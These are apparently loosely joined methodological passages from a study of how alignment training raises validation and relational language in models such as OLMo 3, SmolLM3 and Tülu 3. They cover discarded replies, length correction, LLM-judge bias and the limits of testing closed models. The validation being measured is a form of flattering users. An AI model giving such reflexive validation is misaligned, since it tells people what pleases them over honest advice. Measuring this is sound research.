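Yang and colleagues kept 36% of the base OLMo 3's replies to advice requests, and 47% of those contained validation. If all the replies had been coherent, the rate could have been between 17% (if none of the discarded replies had contained validation) and 81% (if all of them had). The final model's rate of 88% is above this range, so discarding replies can't explain the whole increase in OLMo 3. It could in theory explain the whole increase in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but only if at least three-quarters of the discarded replies would have contained validation.

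Correcting for reply length can hide a real effect. If alignment training makes replies longer partly by adding reassurance, this removes some of what researchers want to measure. They should report results both with and without the correction.

A judge may also call a reply empathetic just because the user's message is emotional. Researchers can check for this by pairing the same plain reply with the neutral and emotional messages and seeing whether the label changes. They should also have the judge score one quality at a time, to avoid the overlap between scores that Chen and colleagues found.

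Chlapanis and colleagues checked their judge by having two of the researchers relabel the answers of three models by hand, then recalculating the study's main result, the correlation between models and people. The two researchers agreed on only 68.9% of labels, but using human labels changed the correlation by an average of just 0.014. Researchers using a crossed design could check the interaction effect the same way, since a judge that is accurate on average might still make more mistakes with base models than with aligned ones.

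Outside researchers can run only half of the experiment on closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can change the user's message, the history and some of the instructions, but they normally can't run the base version or retrain the model on different examples. In the invented example, they would see only the aligned model's rates of 29% and 83%. The 54-point difference would look like strong evidence that context explains relational language, and they couldn't discover that the same messages added only 18 points in the base model.
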